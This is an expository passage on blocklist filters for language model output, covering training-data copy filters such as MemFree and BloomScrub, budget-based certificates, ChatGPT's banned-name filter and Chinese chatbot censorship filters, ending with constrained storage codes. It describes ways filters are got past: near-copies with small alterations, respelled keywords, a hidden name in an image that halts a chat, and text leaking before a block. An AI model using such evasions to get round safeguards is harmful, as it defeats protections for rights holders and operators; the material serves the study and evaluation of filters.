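Language models memorize parts of their training text and sometimes reproduce them, which is a problem if the text is private or under copyright. A filter against copying bans every run of, say, ten tokens that appears in the training text, so it can have billions of entries.

Every entry on the list has ten tokens, so the permitted texts form a shift of finite type, and a filter can enforce the ban exactly by checking a window of ten tokens, however long the list is. The operator still has to store the list and search it each time the model generates a token.

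### MemFree decoding

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, built a filter called MemFree to find out how much a ban of this kind achieves. It works inside the generation loop:

1. The model proposes a token.
2. The software joins it to the nine tokens before it.
3. The software looks up this ten-token run in a stored list of runs from the training set.
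4. If the run is on the list, the software masks the proposed token and the model proposes another. Otherwise the token stays.

The filter needs only one lookup per proposed token, because earlier steps have already checked the runs that end before it. A run may begin in the user's prompt, so if a user pastes in a page of a listed book and asks for more, the filter can block the first token of the continuation.

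A simpler filter would use rejection sampling, discarding any answer that matched the training set. Ippolito and colleagues point out that this can leave the user with no answer when the model assigns very high probability to a memorized text. If the filter compares only whole answers, it would also miss one that copies several sentences and then differs from the source.

Suppose the training set contains the first sentence of *Pride and Prejudice*, each word is one token, and the filter bans runs of five words. A model that has memorized the sentence writes "It is a truth" and proposes "universally". That would complete a listed run, so the filter masks the word, and the model picks "widely" instead. It can then write "acknowledged that a single", because each new five-word run contains the changed word. The next word, "man", would complete "acknowledged that a single man", so the filter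 blocks it too. Continuing like this, the model might produce:

"It is a truth widely acknowledged that a single person in possession of a large fortune must be in need of a wife."

The output contains no banned run, but 19 of its 23 words are Jane Austen's. A copy gets past a ban on n-token runs if every run of n tokens differs from the original by at least one token and none of the altered runs is also on the list. If the banned runs are ten tokens long, a copy can keep 90 percent of a passage's tokens.

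Blocking shorter runs of tokens would leave less of the passage intact, but would also exclude more phrases in common use. Ippolito and colleagues chose ten tokens as a cautious compromise, accepting that their filter might stop a model from writing "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog."

### Storing billions of entries

The main experiment used the GPT-Neo models, which were trained on the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text. An Aho–Corasick machine that matches every ten-token sequence in the Pile could need hundreds of billions of states. MemFree instead uses a Bloom filter, which stores a set compactly but makes occasional mistakes.

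A Bloom filter is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add an entry, the software applies several hash functions, each of which converts the entry into a position in the row. It then sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up a run, it computes the run's positions the same way and checks whether those bits are all 1.

Suppose the row has ten bits and there are two hash functions. The first entry sets bits 2 and 7, and the second sets bits 4 and 9. If a new run hashes to positions 3 and 7, bit 3 is still 0, so the run can't be on the list. If a new run hashes to positions 4 and 7, both bits are 1, so the software reports a false positive, a match for a run that nobody added. False negatives are impossible, because adding an entry sets all its bits to 1 and nothing sets them back to 0.

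The size of the row depends on the number of entries N and the acceptable rate of false positives f:

bits = N × ln(1/f) / (ln 2)²

At a false positive rate of 1 percent, which MemFree uses, the filter needs about 9.6 bits per entry and seven hash functions. Storing each entry's ten tokens directly would take 160 bits, at two bytes per token. Longer runs would not need more bits per entry, and cutting the false positive rate to 0.1 percent would add about 4.8 bits. One processor core can do 10,000 lookups in about 50 milliseconds.

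A filter for all the ten-token runs in the Pile would take up 40.5 gigabytes. To save space, Ippolito and colleagues stored only the runs that occur at least ten times, since models are most likely to memorize text that appears repeatedly in their training data. This reduced the filter to 1.6 gigabytes. By the formula, the two sizes correspond to about 34 billion and 1.3 billion entries.

The full filter would be sound for the list of ten-token runs, because it would never miss one, but it would not be permissive. If each lookup of an innocent run has an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm, the filter would wrongly block at least one token in about 40 percent of original 50-token texts. The damage is usually slight, because the model uses its next choice instead, and Ippolito and colleagues saw no effect on the model's usefulness. The smaller filter isn't sound for the whole training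 set, because it lets through any run that occurs there fewer than ten times.

In the test of this smaller filter, a GPT-Neo model with 6 billion parameters received the first 50 tokens of each of 30,000 training passages. It continued more than 12,000 of them exactly with no filter, and only four with MemFree. Those four passages occurred fewer than ten times, so the filter had never stored them.

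The list also contains many phrases that nobody would call copied. Ippolito and colleagues ran the filter on the reference answers for standard language tasks. Among summaries of US bills, 89 percent contained at least one run that the filter would block, often part of an act's title. The filter matched only 3 percent of the runs, so it would affect few tokens in each summary, and roughly 1 percent of runs would match by accident.

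In a set of Russian texts, however, it matched 43 percent of the runs. GPT-Neo's vocabulary suits English, so a single Russian word may take several tokens, and ten tokens may cover only a short, common phrase. An operator who used the same setting for every language would enforce a much stricter ban in Russian than in English.

### Near-copies

MemFree made the model's output much less similar to the training text, but some of the output was still plainly copied. The model would misspell a word, change the punctuation or spacing, or write "&" for "and", and then continue with the memorized passage, even though nobody had asked it to evade the filter. After the filter blocks one token, most of the context still matches the memorized text, so the most likely next tokens are often the memorized ones. Many of the near-copies that Ippolito and colleagues found under MemFree were lists of numbers.

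Ippolito and colleagues counted near-copies using BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 that measures how many runs of one to four words two texts share. They considered a continuation memorized if it scored above 0.75 against the original. For models with no filter, this gave up to twice as many memorized passages as counting exact copies. A filter that blocked only exact copies would therefore have let up to half of these passages through. The threshold is a judgment call, and they warn that it may include some texts a reader wouldn't consider copies and miss others a reader would.

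Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) measured how likely near-copies are in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. They gave an early Llama model the beginning of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, and it produced the exact continuation with probability 0.143. Two near-copies had probabilities of 0.148 and 0.067, so the probability of producing one of the three was 0.358.

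If a filter discarded only the exact continuation and let the model try again, the two near-copies would rise from a combined 21.5 percent of answers to 25.1 percent. MemFree is stricter, since it would also block any ten-token run that the near-copies shared with the original.

Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extractable if the model had at least a one in a thousand chance of producing it. For the 32-billion-parameter model OLMo 2, 1.42 percent of the Wikipedia passages tested were extractable when only exact copies counted, and 2.57 percent when near-copies also counted. For some passages in the study, the chance of an exact copy was zero and the chance of a near-copy was over 85 percent.

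Adding the near-copies to the blocklist isn't practical. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants that differ from it in at most two tokens. An exact ban on them is still possible, because a program that has the passage could compare the last 50 tokens with it and count the differences. But the program would first have to find the right passage among billions. A Bloom filter can't help with that, because changing one token gives a run an unrelated set of positions in the filter.

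### GitHub Copilot's filter

Copilot is the AI coding assistant of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. According to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), Copilot gained a setting in June 2022 that blocks suggestions of 150 or more characters matching public code, ignoring spaces and line breaks. That is typically a few lines of code, so the setting allows shorter copied passages by design.

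Ippolito and colleagues tested Copilot's filter in 2022 and found that Copilot could still reproduce well-known public code with different variable names or formatting. Sometimes it did this because the prompt was in a different style. In other cases, they gave Copilot only the beginning of a widely copied file, and it continued with small errors or different capitalization that kept the filter from finding a match.

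GitHub now says the filter checks a suggestion together with its surrounding code, about 150 characters in all, and hides the suggestion if there is "a match, or a near match". GitHub doesn't define a near match there, so an outsider can't tell exactly which suggestions the filter should block. The 2022 results may not apply to the current version.

The check compares suggestions with an index of all public repositories on GitHub. GitHub refreshes the index every few months, so code published since the last refresh may be missing. The index also excludes private repositories and code hosted elsewhere. Matches typically occur in fewer than 1 percent of suggestions.

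The blocking mode isn't available in GitHub's Copilot coding agent, which works on tasks in the background, according to *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026). Even if a user has chosen to block matches, the agent keeps the matching code and marks it in its log, with a link to the original. This may be enough for a programmer who wants to check a license, since a link is more useful for that than a missing suggestion, but it relies on someone reading the log.

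### Detecting, rewriting and refusing

Masking one token at a time does not let a model rework a whole sentence. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which MemFree's only visible effect was to change "forecasted" to "forecast" and add an extra space. This made the grammar slightly worse and left the rest of the sentence a copy.

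Their own system, BloomScrub, works on finished answers:

1. A language model writes an answer.
2. The software looks up every 25-character run of the answer in a Bloom filter built from the protected texts. It ignores differences in capitalization, spacing and punctuation, and joins overlapping matches into longer quotes.
3. If the longest quote is below a chosen limit, the user gets the answer.
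4. If not, a language model receives the answer and the list of quotes, and rewrites the answer to remove them. The software then checks the new version.
5. If long quotes remain after a fixed number of rewrites, the system can refuse to answer.

Working with characters avoids the problem that the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. Joining matches also catches some text that no article contains. If the end of one protected sentence overlaps with the beginning of another, the filter treats the combined text as one long quote.

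Zhang and colleagues tested the system on two collections of news articles, 28,000 from the New York Times (NewsSpan) and 10,000 from CNN and the Daily Mail (NewsQA). They trained a small Llama model on the articles, gave it the first 200 tokens of each, and compared its answers with the next 200. The table gives the length in characters of the longest overlap in any answer.

| Method | NewsSpan | NewsQA |
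|---|---|---|
| No defense | 542 | 314 |
| MemFree | 73 | 164 |
| BloomScrub | 54 | 50 |
| BloomScrub with refusals | 41 | 42 |

Each figure comes from the single worst answer, so small differences mean little. But BloomScrub's advantage over no defense is large on both sets, as is its advantage over MemFree on NewsQA. Instructing the model not to reproduce copyrighted text did not help by this measure. The longest overlap was still 542 characters on NewsSpan and rose to 575 on NewsQA.

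BloomScrub's rewriting also preserved most of the content. On factual questions about the articles, the NewsSpan score was 47.8 percent with BloomScrub and 47.9 percent without it, and the NewsQA score did not change.

The comparison in the table covers only the article that each prompt came from. Zhang and colleagues also searched for quotes from anywhere in the collection. Without refusals, 10.9 percent of NewsSpan answers and 5.6 percent of NewsQA answers still contained a quote of more than 50 characters. With refusals and a limit of 50 characters, none did, but the average relevance of the answers fell from 2.9 to 2.6 out of 5 on NewsSpan and from 3.3 to 3.1 on NewsQA.

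Many of the remaining quotes contained long names, such as "the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints", which is 62 characters long and has no equally good paraphrase. The version without refusals can leave such a name in place, while the version with refusals may have to withhold an accurate answer because it contains the name.

### What BloomScrub certifies

The certificate applies only when refusals are on. It states that no answer will contain a verbatim quote from the listed texts longer than the chosen limit. The limit must be at least 25 characters, because the Bloom filter doesn't detect anything shorter.

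The certificate holds regardless of how either language model behaves. If the rewriting model ignores its instructions, the check fails again and the system refuses. A false positive in the Bloom filter can cause an unnecessary rewrite or refusal, but it can't make the check miss a real quote. The system is therefore sound for long verbatim quotes from the list, but it isn't permissive, because of the false positives and the stitched quotes.

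The certificate limits the length of each quote but not the total amount of copying. One NewsQA answer shared 84 words with the original article, spread over several passages; the maximum with no defense was 117. The certificate also applies to one answer at a time, so a user can still collect short quotes over many answers.

The filter protects only the texts added to it, and only their wording, not their meaning. An answer could still restate an article's argument paragraph by paragraph in new words. Zhang and colleagues say that removing long quotes is necessary but not sufficient for reducing copyright risk, and they consider a certificate against non-literal copying an open problem.

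### Do longer lists block more ordinary text?

*What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (Vijayavallabh, 2026) measured what fraction of tokens in ordinary text a blocklist would block, for three lists of book passages and two lengths of banned run. Contrary to what the study set out to show, the copy filter did not become more of a nuisance as its list grew, even though each added book brings more phrases that other people might write by chance.

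| Passages on the list | Blocked, 10-token runs | Blocked, 8-token runs |
|---|---|---|
| 758 | 0.000% | 0.000% |
| 4,935 | 0.140% | 0.147% |
| 9,870 | 0.140% | 0.147% |

Lengthening the list from 758 passages to 4,935 raised the figure from zero to only about one token in 700, and doubling it to 9,870 made no difference at this precision. Vijayavallabh concludes that the harm to ordinary text doesn't grow as the list does.

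That is good evidence for lists of this size, but the longest has only 2.24 million runs, while MemFree's filter for the Pile has over a billion. The longest list also comes from books, whose sentences are more distinctive than the titles of statutes or the boilerplate in a software license. The result is therefore more reassuring for a company that wants to protect a catalog of novels than for one that wants to ban its entire training set.

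The blocklist also prevented most of the copying it was meant to stop. Vijayavallabh trained a model to memorize passages from novels, then measured recall, the share of a passage's words that the output reproduced in nearly verbatim stretches of at least 20 words. The blocklist reduced recall from 41.9 percent to 2.0 percent. It intervened at about 1 percent of steps when the model was reciting and never on 850 ordinary prompts, so it did not affect the quality of the answers to those prompts.

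Vijayavallabh had also predicted that looser copies would get through. The study tested this with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of one text appears in another in the same order, possibly with gaps. Without the blocklist, 52 of 100 outputs scored at least 0.5 against the original, compared with none when it was on.

This result is much better than MemFree's near-copies would suggest. One likely reason is that Ippolito and colleagues always had the model pick its most likely token, which tends to return it to the memorized passage after each forced change. A model that picks tokens at random has more chances to diverge from the passage. The texts also differed, since the Pile includes code, licenses and lists of numbers, which leave less room for variation than a novel. An operator should therefore test for near-copies with the model, settings and kind of text the service will use.

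### Budgets instead of lists

A blocklist protects only the works on it. Some newer methods try to protect unlisted works by limiting how far a system's output may depart from that of a model not trained on those works. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) uses a safe model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text, and a more capable risky model whose training data may include copyrighted books.

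At each step, both models assign probabilities to the next token, and the software blends them, staying as close to the risky model as a budget allows. Any unused budget carries forward. Where the two models assign similar probabilities, following the risky one uses little of the budget. When the risky model begins to reproduce a novel, its probabilities differ sharply from the safe model's, and the budget runs down quickly. In tests, the method closed up to 75 percent of the gap in copying between the two models.

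The budget limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If q(y) is the probability that the system writes text y, and p(y) is the safe model's probability of writing it, the divergence is the average of

ln(q(y) / p(y))

over the texts that the system writes. The unit is the nat, which is like a bit but uses natural logarithms. A passage that the safe model would write with probability e⁻ˢ has a *surprisal* of S nats.

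Suppose a system recites a passage in a fraction a of its outputs and otherwise behaves like the safe model. Each recitation contributes about S nats, so the average divergence is roughly a × S. With a budget of K nats, a can be as high as about K/S. Once K reaches S, the system can recite the passage every time without exceeding its budget.

Vijayavallabh applied this to the settings that He and colleagues use, which allow 3 nats per token, or 600 nats for a 200-token answer. The study tested 758 protected passages of 64 tokens each. All had a surprisal below 600 nats, with a median of about 205, so the certificate rules out nothing for any of them.

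At this setting, a model that had memorized protected passages still reproduced only about 1 percent of their words in near-verbatim stretches when asked once. The method works fairly well in practice, but its certificate doesn't explain why. With a budget of 0.5 nats per token, the certificate does provide a guarantee, but a weak one that limits the chance of reciting a typical 50-token stretch to 63 percent.

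A budget that doesn't grow with the length of the answer gives a far stronger guarantee. In the method Vijayavallabh proposes, the safe model writes 64 complete answers and a scoring program picks one. The user can receive a given text only if it is among the 64, so its probability is at most 64 times its probability under the safe model. The budget is therefore at most ln 64, or 4.16 nats, however long the answer is. For the same 50-token stretch, this limits the probability to about 1 in 10⁶⁷.

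A blocklist restricts only the strings on it, by giving them a probability of zero. A budget doesn't rule out any string that the safe model could write, but it limits the probability of every text, including near-copies and books that nobody thought to list. The limit for a near-copy depends on how likely the safe model is to write it, which an auditor would have to estimate by sampling.

The blocklist requires the protected works, or at least a Bloom filter made from them, while the budget requires a model that was never trained on those works, which an operator may find harder to verify. When Vijayavallabh deliberately trained safe models on protected passages, choosing among 64 answers increased leakage up to sevenfold.

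The budget also takes more computing than a blocklist. On a server that runs only the safe model, writing 64 answers took about 22 times as much computing as anchored decoding, while a blocklist needs a quick lookup per token. The answers can't be better than the best the safe model writes, and Comma-7B, the largest openly licensed model that passed Vijayavallabh's checks, is far behind the leading models. An operator who accepts these limits could run both, using the blocklist for known works and the budget for the rest.

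## Banned names and keywords in public chatbots

Even a short blocklist can cause trouble. In late 2024, users of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT discovered a filter with six known entries, all people's names.

### Six names that stopped ChatGPT

A Reddit user asked about the name "David Mayer" on 26 November 2024, and many others tried it over the following weekend. When they asked who David Mayer was, ChatGPT stopped partway through its answer, deleted the text it had already shown, and displayed "I'm unable to produce a response," according to the Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024). 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported the same error for two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. Typing any of the three names anywhere in a prompt ended the chat. Other users also reported Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza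 as blocked names.

Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reports that these names caused no errors in OpenAI's API, which lets developers use the company's models in their own software. The block therefore came from a separate filter in ChatGPT rather than from the language model itself. That filter probably checked answers as well as prompts, because 404 Media found that the error appeared even when a prompt contained the name only in reverse.

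OpenAI first said that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. It later said one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" the name David Mayer. By Tuesday, 3 December, ChatGPT could write the name again, but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that the other five names still produced the error. OpenAI declined to comment on individual cases. Some reporters asked ChatGPT for an explanation, but its replies are not good evidence, because a model may have no information about a filter that runs outside it.

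Reporters traced the filter to Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. Fortune (2023) reported that ChatGPT had falsely named him among the people found guilty in a bribery case. His lawyers said he had reported the bribes and was never charged. Hood threatened to sue for defamation. Ars Technica reports that the dispute ended in April 2023, when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements, and that his name was stopping ChatGPT by the middle of that year.

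The timing makes this a convincing explanation for Hood's name, but the evidence is weaker for the others. Turley had also complained publicly about a false accusation, though he says he never sued and OpenAI never contacted him. Zittrain says he never asked for a block. When Ars Technica tested the name of Mark Walters, a radio host who had sued OpenAI for defamation, ChatGPT wrote it normally. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* therefore disputes Ars Technica's headline claim to "know why" and calls the published explanations speculation.

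| Name | Best-known bearer | Possible reason for the block | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Australian mayor | Threatened to sue | Blocked, December 2024 |
| Jonathan Turley | US law professor | Complained of a false accusation | Blocked, April 2025 |
| Guido Scorza | Italian data protection expert | Wrote about having his data deleted | Blocked, December 2024 |
| Jonathan Zittrain | US law professor | Unknown | Blocked, December 2024 |
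| David Faber | US news anchor | Unknown | Blocked, December 2024 |
| David Mayer | Several people | A mistake, according to OpenAI | Released, December 2024 |

MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative US advocacy group, ran the April 2025 test of Turley's name. It asked ChatGPT about him several times and got the error every time. It is unclear whether OpenAI has unblocked the remaining names since then.

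### One string, many people

The filter seems to have enforced its list reliably, since Ars Technica found that the names consistently stopped ChatGPT in any context. The problem was that OpenAI used a name as a proxy for a person and, in Hood's case at least, the person as a proxy for a false claim.

Many people are called David Mayer. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a student of that name. One David Mayer, a theater historian in Manchester, had already suffered from name matching because a Chechen rebel on a terror watch list had used his name as an alias. According to The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024), the confusion disrupted his travel, froze his financial transactions and blocked some of his academic correspondence. He died in 2023, the year before ChatGPT users noticed the block.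 OpenAI would not say whether the block was related to his case.

A name can appear in true statements as well as false ones, even if only one person has it. Hood objected to one accusation, but a ban on his name also blocks the correct account, in which he exposed the bribery. The bank's filter had the same problem when it blocked a warning that quoted "guaranteed returns". In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024) complains that the company dealt with a false story about him by erasing him. He asks whether people should have a right to be known, alongside the right to be forgotten that European law gives them.

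A filter that bans a name can still let through text about a person with that name. The Wall Street Journal notes that ChatGPT readily answered questions about "David de Rothschild", whose full name is David Mayer de Rothschild. Similarly, a false claim about "the Australian mayor who once worked at Note Printing Australia" would contain no banned string, but anyone who knew Hood's career would recognize him.

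The filter let anyone end a conversation by getting a listed name into it. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, showed this with a picture of a math equation that had "David Mayer" written on it in faint lettering. ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture, and a user who hadn't noticed the lettering would not have known why. Ars Technica points out that a website owner could also add a listed name to a page to stop ChatGPT from processing it. The blocklist made the service less reliable even for people who had no interest in any of the six names.

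A mask would have avoided this problem, because the model would have continued with different words. But masks work badly for names: if the software masks "Mayer" after "David", the model may write a different surname, and the rest of the sentence becomes a claim about someone else. A company that wants to avoid false statements about people might reasonably prefer an error message. It could also replace the name with a marker such as "[name withheld]" and let the answer continue, though readers could often guess who was meant.

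Techdirt argues that blocking names may be the cheapest way to avoid legal threats, but that it isn't sensible and can't scale. It says people who publish a chatbot's output without checking it should be liable instead. That would remove much of the legal reason for the filter, but it would not help someone whose neighbors read a false accusation in a private chat. In 2023, OpenAI could block a person's name with near certainty but had no reliable way to stop a model from inventing a particular claim about them.

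### Filters that the law requires

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services require chatbot providers to uphold "core socialist values" and not to generate content that may harm national security or that other laws forbid. These rules apply to what the content means, so a company that wants to use a blocklist has to find strings that stand in for the prohibited meanings.

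In February 2026, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues presented *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* at NDSS, a network security conference. They studied how five companies censor their chatbots: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao (ByteDance), Kimi (Moonshot AI) and Qwen (Alibaba).

A company can also train its model to refuse sensitive questions or give approved answers, but this is less predictable than a filter. Ablove and colleagues asked Qwen five times in Chinese why Qin Gang, a former foreign minister, had lost his post. Once, Qwen denied that he had been dismissed and called the change a normal rotation of officials. The other four times, it described his dismissal and the reports about its cause. When a question triggered a trained refusal, it did so in only three of five runs on average. The researchers argue that companies need separate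 filters because training alone can't meet a strict legal standard.

To find these filters, the researchers worked with three experts on Chinese censorship to write 80 sensitive questions, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. They put the resulting 240 questions to each service five times between 9 and 16 March 2025, for a total of 6,000 tests. Their software typed each question into a new chat, as a person would, and recorded what appeared on the screen. It also decrypted the traffic between the browser and the service, so the researchers could compare what the browser received with what it displayed.

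The table shows how many questions each service blocked in at least one of the five runs.

| Service | English (of 80) | Simplified Chinese (of 80) | Traditional Chinese (of 80) | Total (of 240) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 |

The researchers chose the questions to trigger filters, so these figures don't measure how often ordinary users are blocked. They do show that companies under the same law enforce very different bans. A service with a low count isn't necessarily open, because trained refusals and approved answers don't count as blocks. The services change often, so the results describe them only as of early 2025.

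### Blocking the question

All five services could block a question before the model began to answer, though Baidu-Chat did so only once. If any of the other four blocked a question at this stage in one run, it did so in all five runs. Qwen, for example, blocked the same 33 questions in every run, for a total of 165 blocks.

We would expect a fixed list to give the same result each time it receives the same string, but a more complex program could too. The researchers therefore looked for the words responsible. They extracted names and other sensitive terms from each blocked question and submitted them to the service singly and in combination. For every blocked question, at least one term or combination triggered the filter by itself.

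The differences between languages are further evidence, because a filter that judged meaning well would treat a question and its translation alike. Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao each blocked the same questions in simplified and traditional Chinese, but a largely different set in English. At this stage, Qwen blocked the English versions of two of the three questions about disputed sovereignty but usually answered the Chinese versions in full. Kimi blocked "Who is the leader of China?" in simplified characters but not in traditional ones.

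The evidence for keyword matching is strong, although the researchers could not inspect the filters directly. When they respelled the sensitive words, every blocked question got past the input filters, which is consistent with keyword matching because no list can cover every respelling. The evidence does not completely rule out a trained classifier, which might also react to isolated terms and work better in one language than another.

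Some lists include well-known code phrases for banned topics. Kimi, DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao all blocked the question "What does 'May 35th' mean?" in both forms of Chinese. May has 31 days, so "May 35th" is 4 June, the date of the 1989 crackdown in Tiananmen Square. People adopted the phrase to avoid filters on the real date, and the companies evidently learned of it. The ban also blocks people who only want to know what the phrase means.

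Bans on combinations of keywords can require more memory than bans on single phrases. Ablove and colleagues cite a 2016 study of the messaging app WeChat, which found that some keyword combinations triggered censorship. Like the ban on sending after reading, a rule that blocks any text containing both of two keywords, however far apart, can't be enforced by checking a fixed-size window of text, but a finite automaton can enforce it easily.

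### Blocking the answer

All five services also blocked answers that the model had already begun to write, but much less consistently. The study reports 349 cases in which a service blocked the answer to a question at this stage in at least one run. There were only 240 questions, so the study seems to count a question once for each service that blocked its answer. In only 29 of the 349 cases, about 8 percent, did the service block the answer at this stage in all five runs.

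A language model usually picks its tokens partly at random, so it words each answer differently. One answer may contain a listed string and the next may not. An exact filter should block the first and pass the second, so inconsistent blocking does not by itself show that the output filters failed.

Suppose a chatbot answers each question five times, and each new answer has a 60 percent chance of containing a listed string. A filter that never made a mistake would block about 99 percent of the questions at least once (1 − 0.4⁵), but only about 7.8 percent of them all five times (0.6⁵).

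This is close to the observed share, but the match is partly luck because questions differ in how likely they are to produce a listed string. The calculation shows that a fixed list could produce such inconsistent results, but not that the services use one. A filter that made random errors could produce similar figures.

The most reliably blocked questions support the explanation. DeepSeek blocked its answer to "Who is the leader of China?", which is hard to answer without writing "Xi Jinping", in at least four of the five runs in every language. Baidu-Chat was similarly consistent in blocking its answers about the sources of tension between the US and China. Such answers tend to mention territorial disputes in the South China Sea.

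The first example, like the ChatGPT case, also shows a filter blocking harmless text because it shares a string with the text the ban targets. A ban on the name of China's president blocks a factual answer that the government itself would give.

Web searches may add to the variation. DeepSeek completed a search in about 15 percent of the tests that got past its input filter. It gave an unblocked answer in 22 percent of the tests with a completed search, compared with 88 percent when it skipped the search. Search results may introduce listed strings into the answer, or DeepSeek may have searched more often when the question was sensitive. The study did not separate these two explanations.

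Some services also blocked questions after the search but before the answer, which Kimi did 121 times. The figure of 29 therefore somewhat understates how consistently the services withheld information, because a question could go unanswered in all five runs without being blocked at the output stage every time.

### Text that arrives before the block

The services send answers in small chunks as the model writes them, so when a service blocked an answer, the user's machine had often already received most of it. Blocked answers from DeepSeek and Qwen were on average nearly as long as complete ones by the time the filter stopped them, while Kimi's were more often cut short. Baidu-Chat sent the entire answer and relied on the browser to display only part of it, sometimes just a word or two.

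In one test, the researchers asked Qwen who leads China. The network traffic contained a complete 34-word answer that named Xi Jinping and described his position, but the screen showed only a warning about inappropriate content.

With DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, users could sometimes see the text without inspecting their network traffic, because it appeared briefly on the screen before a warning replaced it. ChatGPT's filter also deleted text that users had already seen. Even if a user missed the text, software on their machine may have saved a copy.

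When a block came after a search, the service had already returned links to relevant web pages, an average of 27 per question for Kimi and 18 for DeepSeek. Some of the linked sites, including Wikipedia and the New York Times, are inaccessible from mainland China without special tools.

The services could prevent these leaks by holding text back until the filter had cleared it. The delay would be short because the filter needs to hold back only text that might be the beginning of a listed string. If "Xi Jinping" was the string that triggered Qwen's filter, the user's machine would have received only the six harmless words before the name.

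But these services try to withdraw the whole answer, not just the listed string, so they would have to hold all of it back until the model finished. At 50 tokens per second, the user would wait ten seconds for a 500-token answer instead of starting to read almost immediately.

Ablove and colleagues attribute the leaks to the pressure of global competition and note that the companies may fix them. A company could avoid both the leak and the long wait by ending the answer just before the listed string. The user would then get a fragment, which might still be sensitive in a way the list did not capture.

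This choice doesn't arise for input filters, because the whole question is available before the model writes anything. But input filters can't replace output filters, because an answer can contain a banned string that the question doesn't. For example, "Who is the leader of China?" doesn't contain the leader's name.

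## Storage codes: carrying any message around forbidden patterns

Chinese internet users wrote "May 35th" to get around a ban on the date 4 June. Engineers who design disks and tapes use a similar workaround. Their hardware handles certain bit patterns badly, so they ban those patterns and encode each file as a sequence that avoids them. Customers can then store any file, including one full of the banned patterns. A theorem determines how much information such sequences can carry, and it applies equally to a language model's blocklist.

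### Why disks and tapes forbid patterns

At each tick of its clock, a magnetic drive records a 1 by reversing the direction of magnetization on the track, or a 0 by leaving it unchanged. When the drive reads the track back, each reversal produces a voltage pulse. Marcus and colleagues describe two kinds of read error. If two reversals are too close together, their pulses interfere, and the drive may miss one or read 01 as 10. If there are no reversals for a long time, the drive has no pulses to correct its clock, so it may miscount the 0s.

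Engineers therefore set a minimum and a maximum for the number of 0s between 1s. One rule for floppy disks requires one to three 0s, which amounts to a blocklist with the entries 11 and 0000. The rule for CDs and DVDs requires two to ten. Other bans keep the data from containing the special pattern that a drive looks for to find the start of a block. One tape system banned a 24-bit pattern for this reason, along with its three most likely misreadings.

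A drive needs a reversible code because replacing a forbidden bit with a different one, as a language model's software does with tokens, would corrupt the file.

### Capacity

Picking out one of M possibilities takes log₂ M bits. If a rule permits N(n) strings of n symbols, each string can carry log₂ N(n) bits, or log₂ N(n) / n bits per symbol. The rule's capacity is the limit of this ratio as n grows. It equals the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which each extra symbol multiplies the number of permitted strings for large n.

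Suppose the only ban is on 11. A permitted string of n symbols ends in either 0 or 1. If it ends in 0, the first n−1 symbols can be any permitted string. If it ends in 1, the symbol before that must be 0, and the first n−2 symbols can be any permitted string. Therefore

N(n) = N(n−1) + N(n−2)

There are two permitted strings of length 1 and three of length 2, and the counts continue with the Fibonacci numbers 5, 8, 13, 21 and so on. In the long run, each extra symbol multiplies the count by a factor x that satisfies x² = x + 1, so x = (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.618. The capacity is log₂ 1.618, or about 0.694 bits per symbol, so a file of 1,000 bits needs at least about 1,440 symbols.

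Stricter rules leave less. The capacity is about 0.552 under the floppy disk rule and 0.542 under the CD rule.

### Codes with and without states

The simplest code for the ban on 11 writes 00 for each 0 in the file and 10 for each 1. Every pair ends in 0, so 11 never appears. To recover the file, the drive reads the first symbol of each pair. The code stores one bit in two symbols, a rate of 1/2, so a 1,000-bit file takes 2,000 symbols.

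This code would break the floppy disk rule, since a file of 0s would become an unbroken run of 0s. Modified frequency modulation fixes this by making the code for a 0 depend on the previous bit. It writes 01 for a 1. For a 0, it writes 10 if the previous bit was 0, and 00 if it was 1. The rate is still 1/2, which is about 91 percent of the maximum the rule allows.

When the string 11 is the only one forbidden, a capacity of 0.694 bits per symbol suggests that two bits should fit in three symbols. Two bits need four blocks, and five blocks of three symbols are permitted (000, 001, 010, 100 and 101). But a block that ends in 1 can't come directly before one that starts with 1, because joining them would produce 11. For the blocks to work in any order, the code has to drop either the two that end in 1 or the two that start with 1, which leaves only three.

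Longer blocks would solve the problem, but the shortest that work at this rate turn 12 bits into 18 symbols, which takes a table of 4,096 entries. A code with two states needs only eight. Marcus and colleagues give one for the ban on 00, and swapping the 0s and 1s in its output gives this code for the ban on 11:

| Bits to store | In state A | In state B |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | write 100, stay in A | write 010, go to A |
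| 01 | write 100, go to B | write 000, go to A |
| 10 | write 001, go to B | write 010, stay in B |
| 11 | write 101, go to B | write 000, stay in B |

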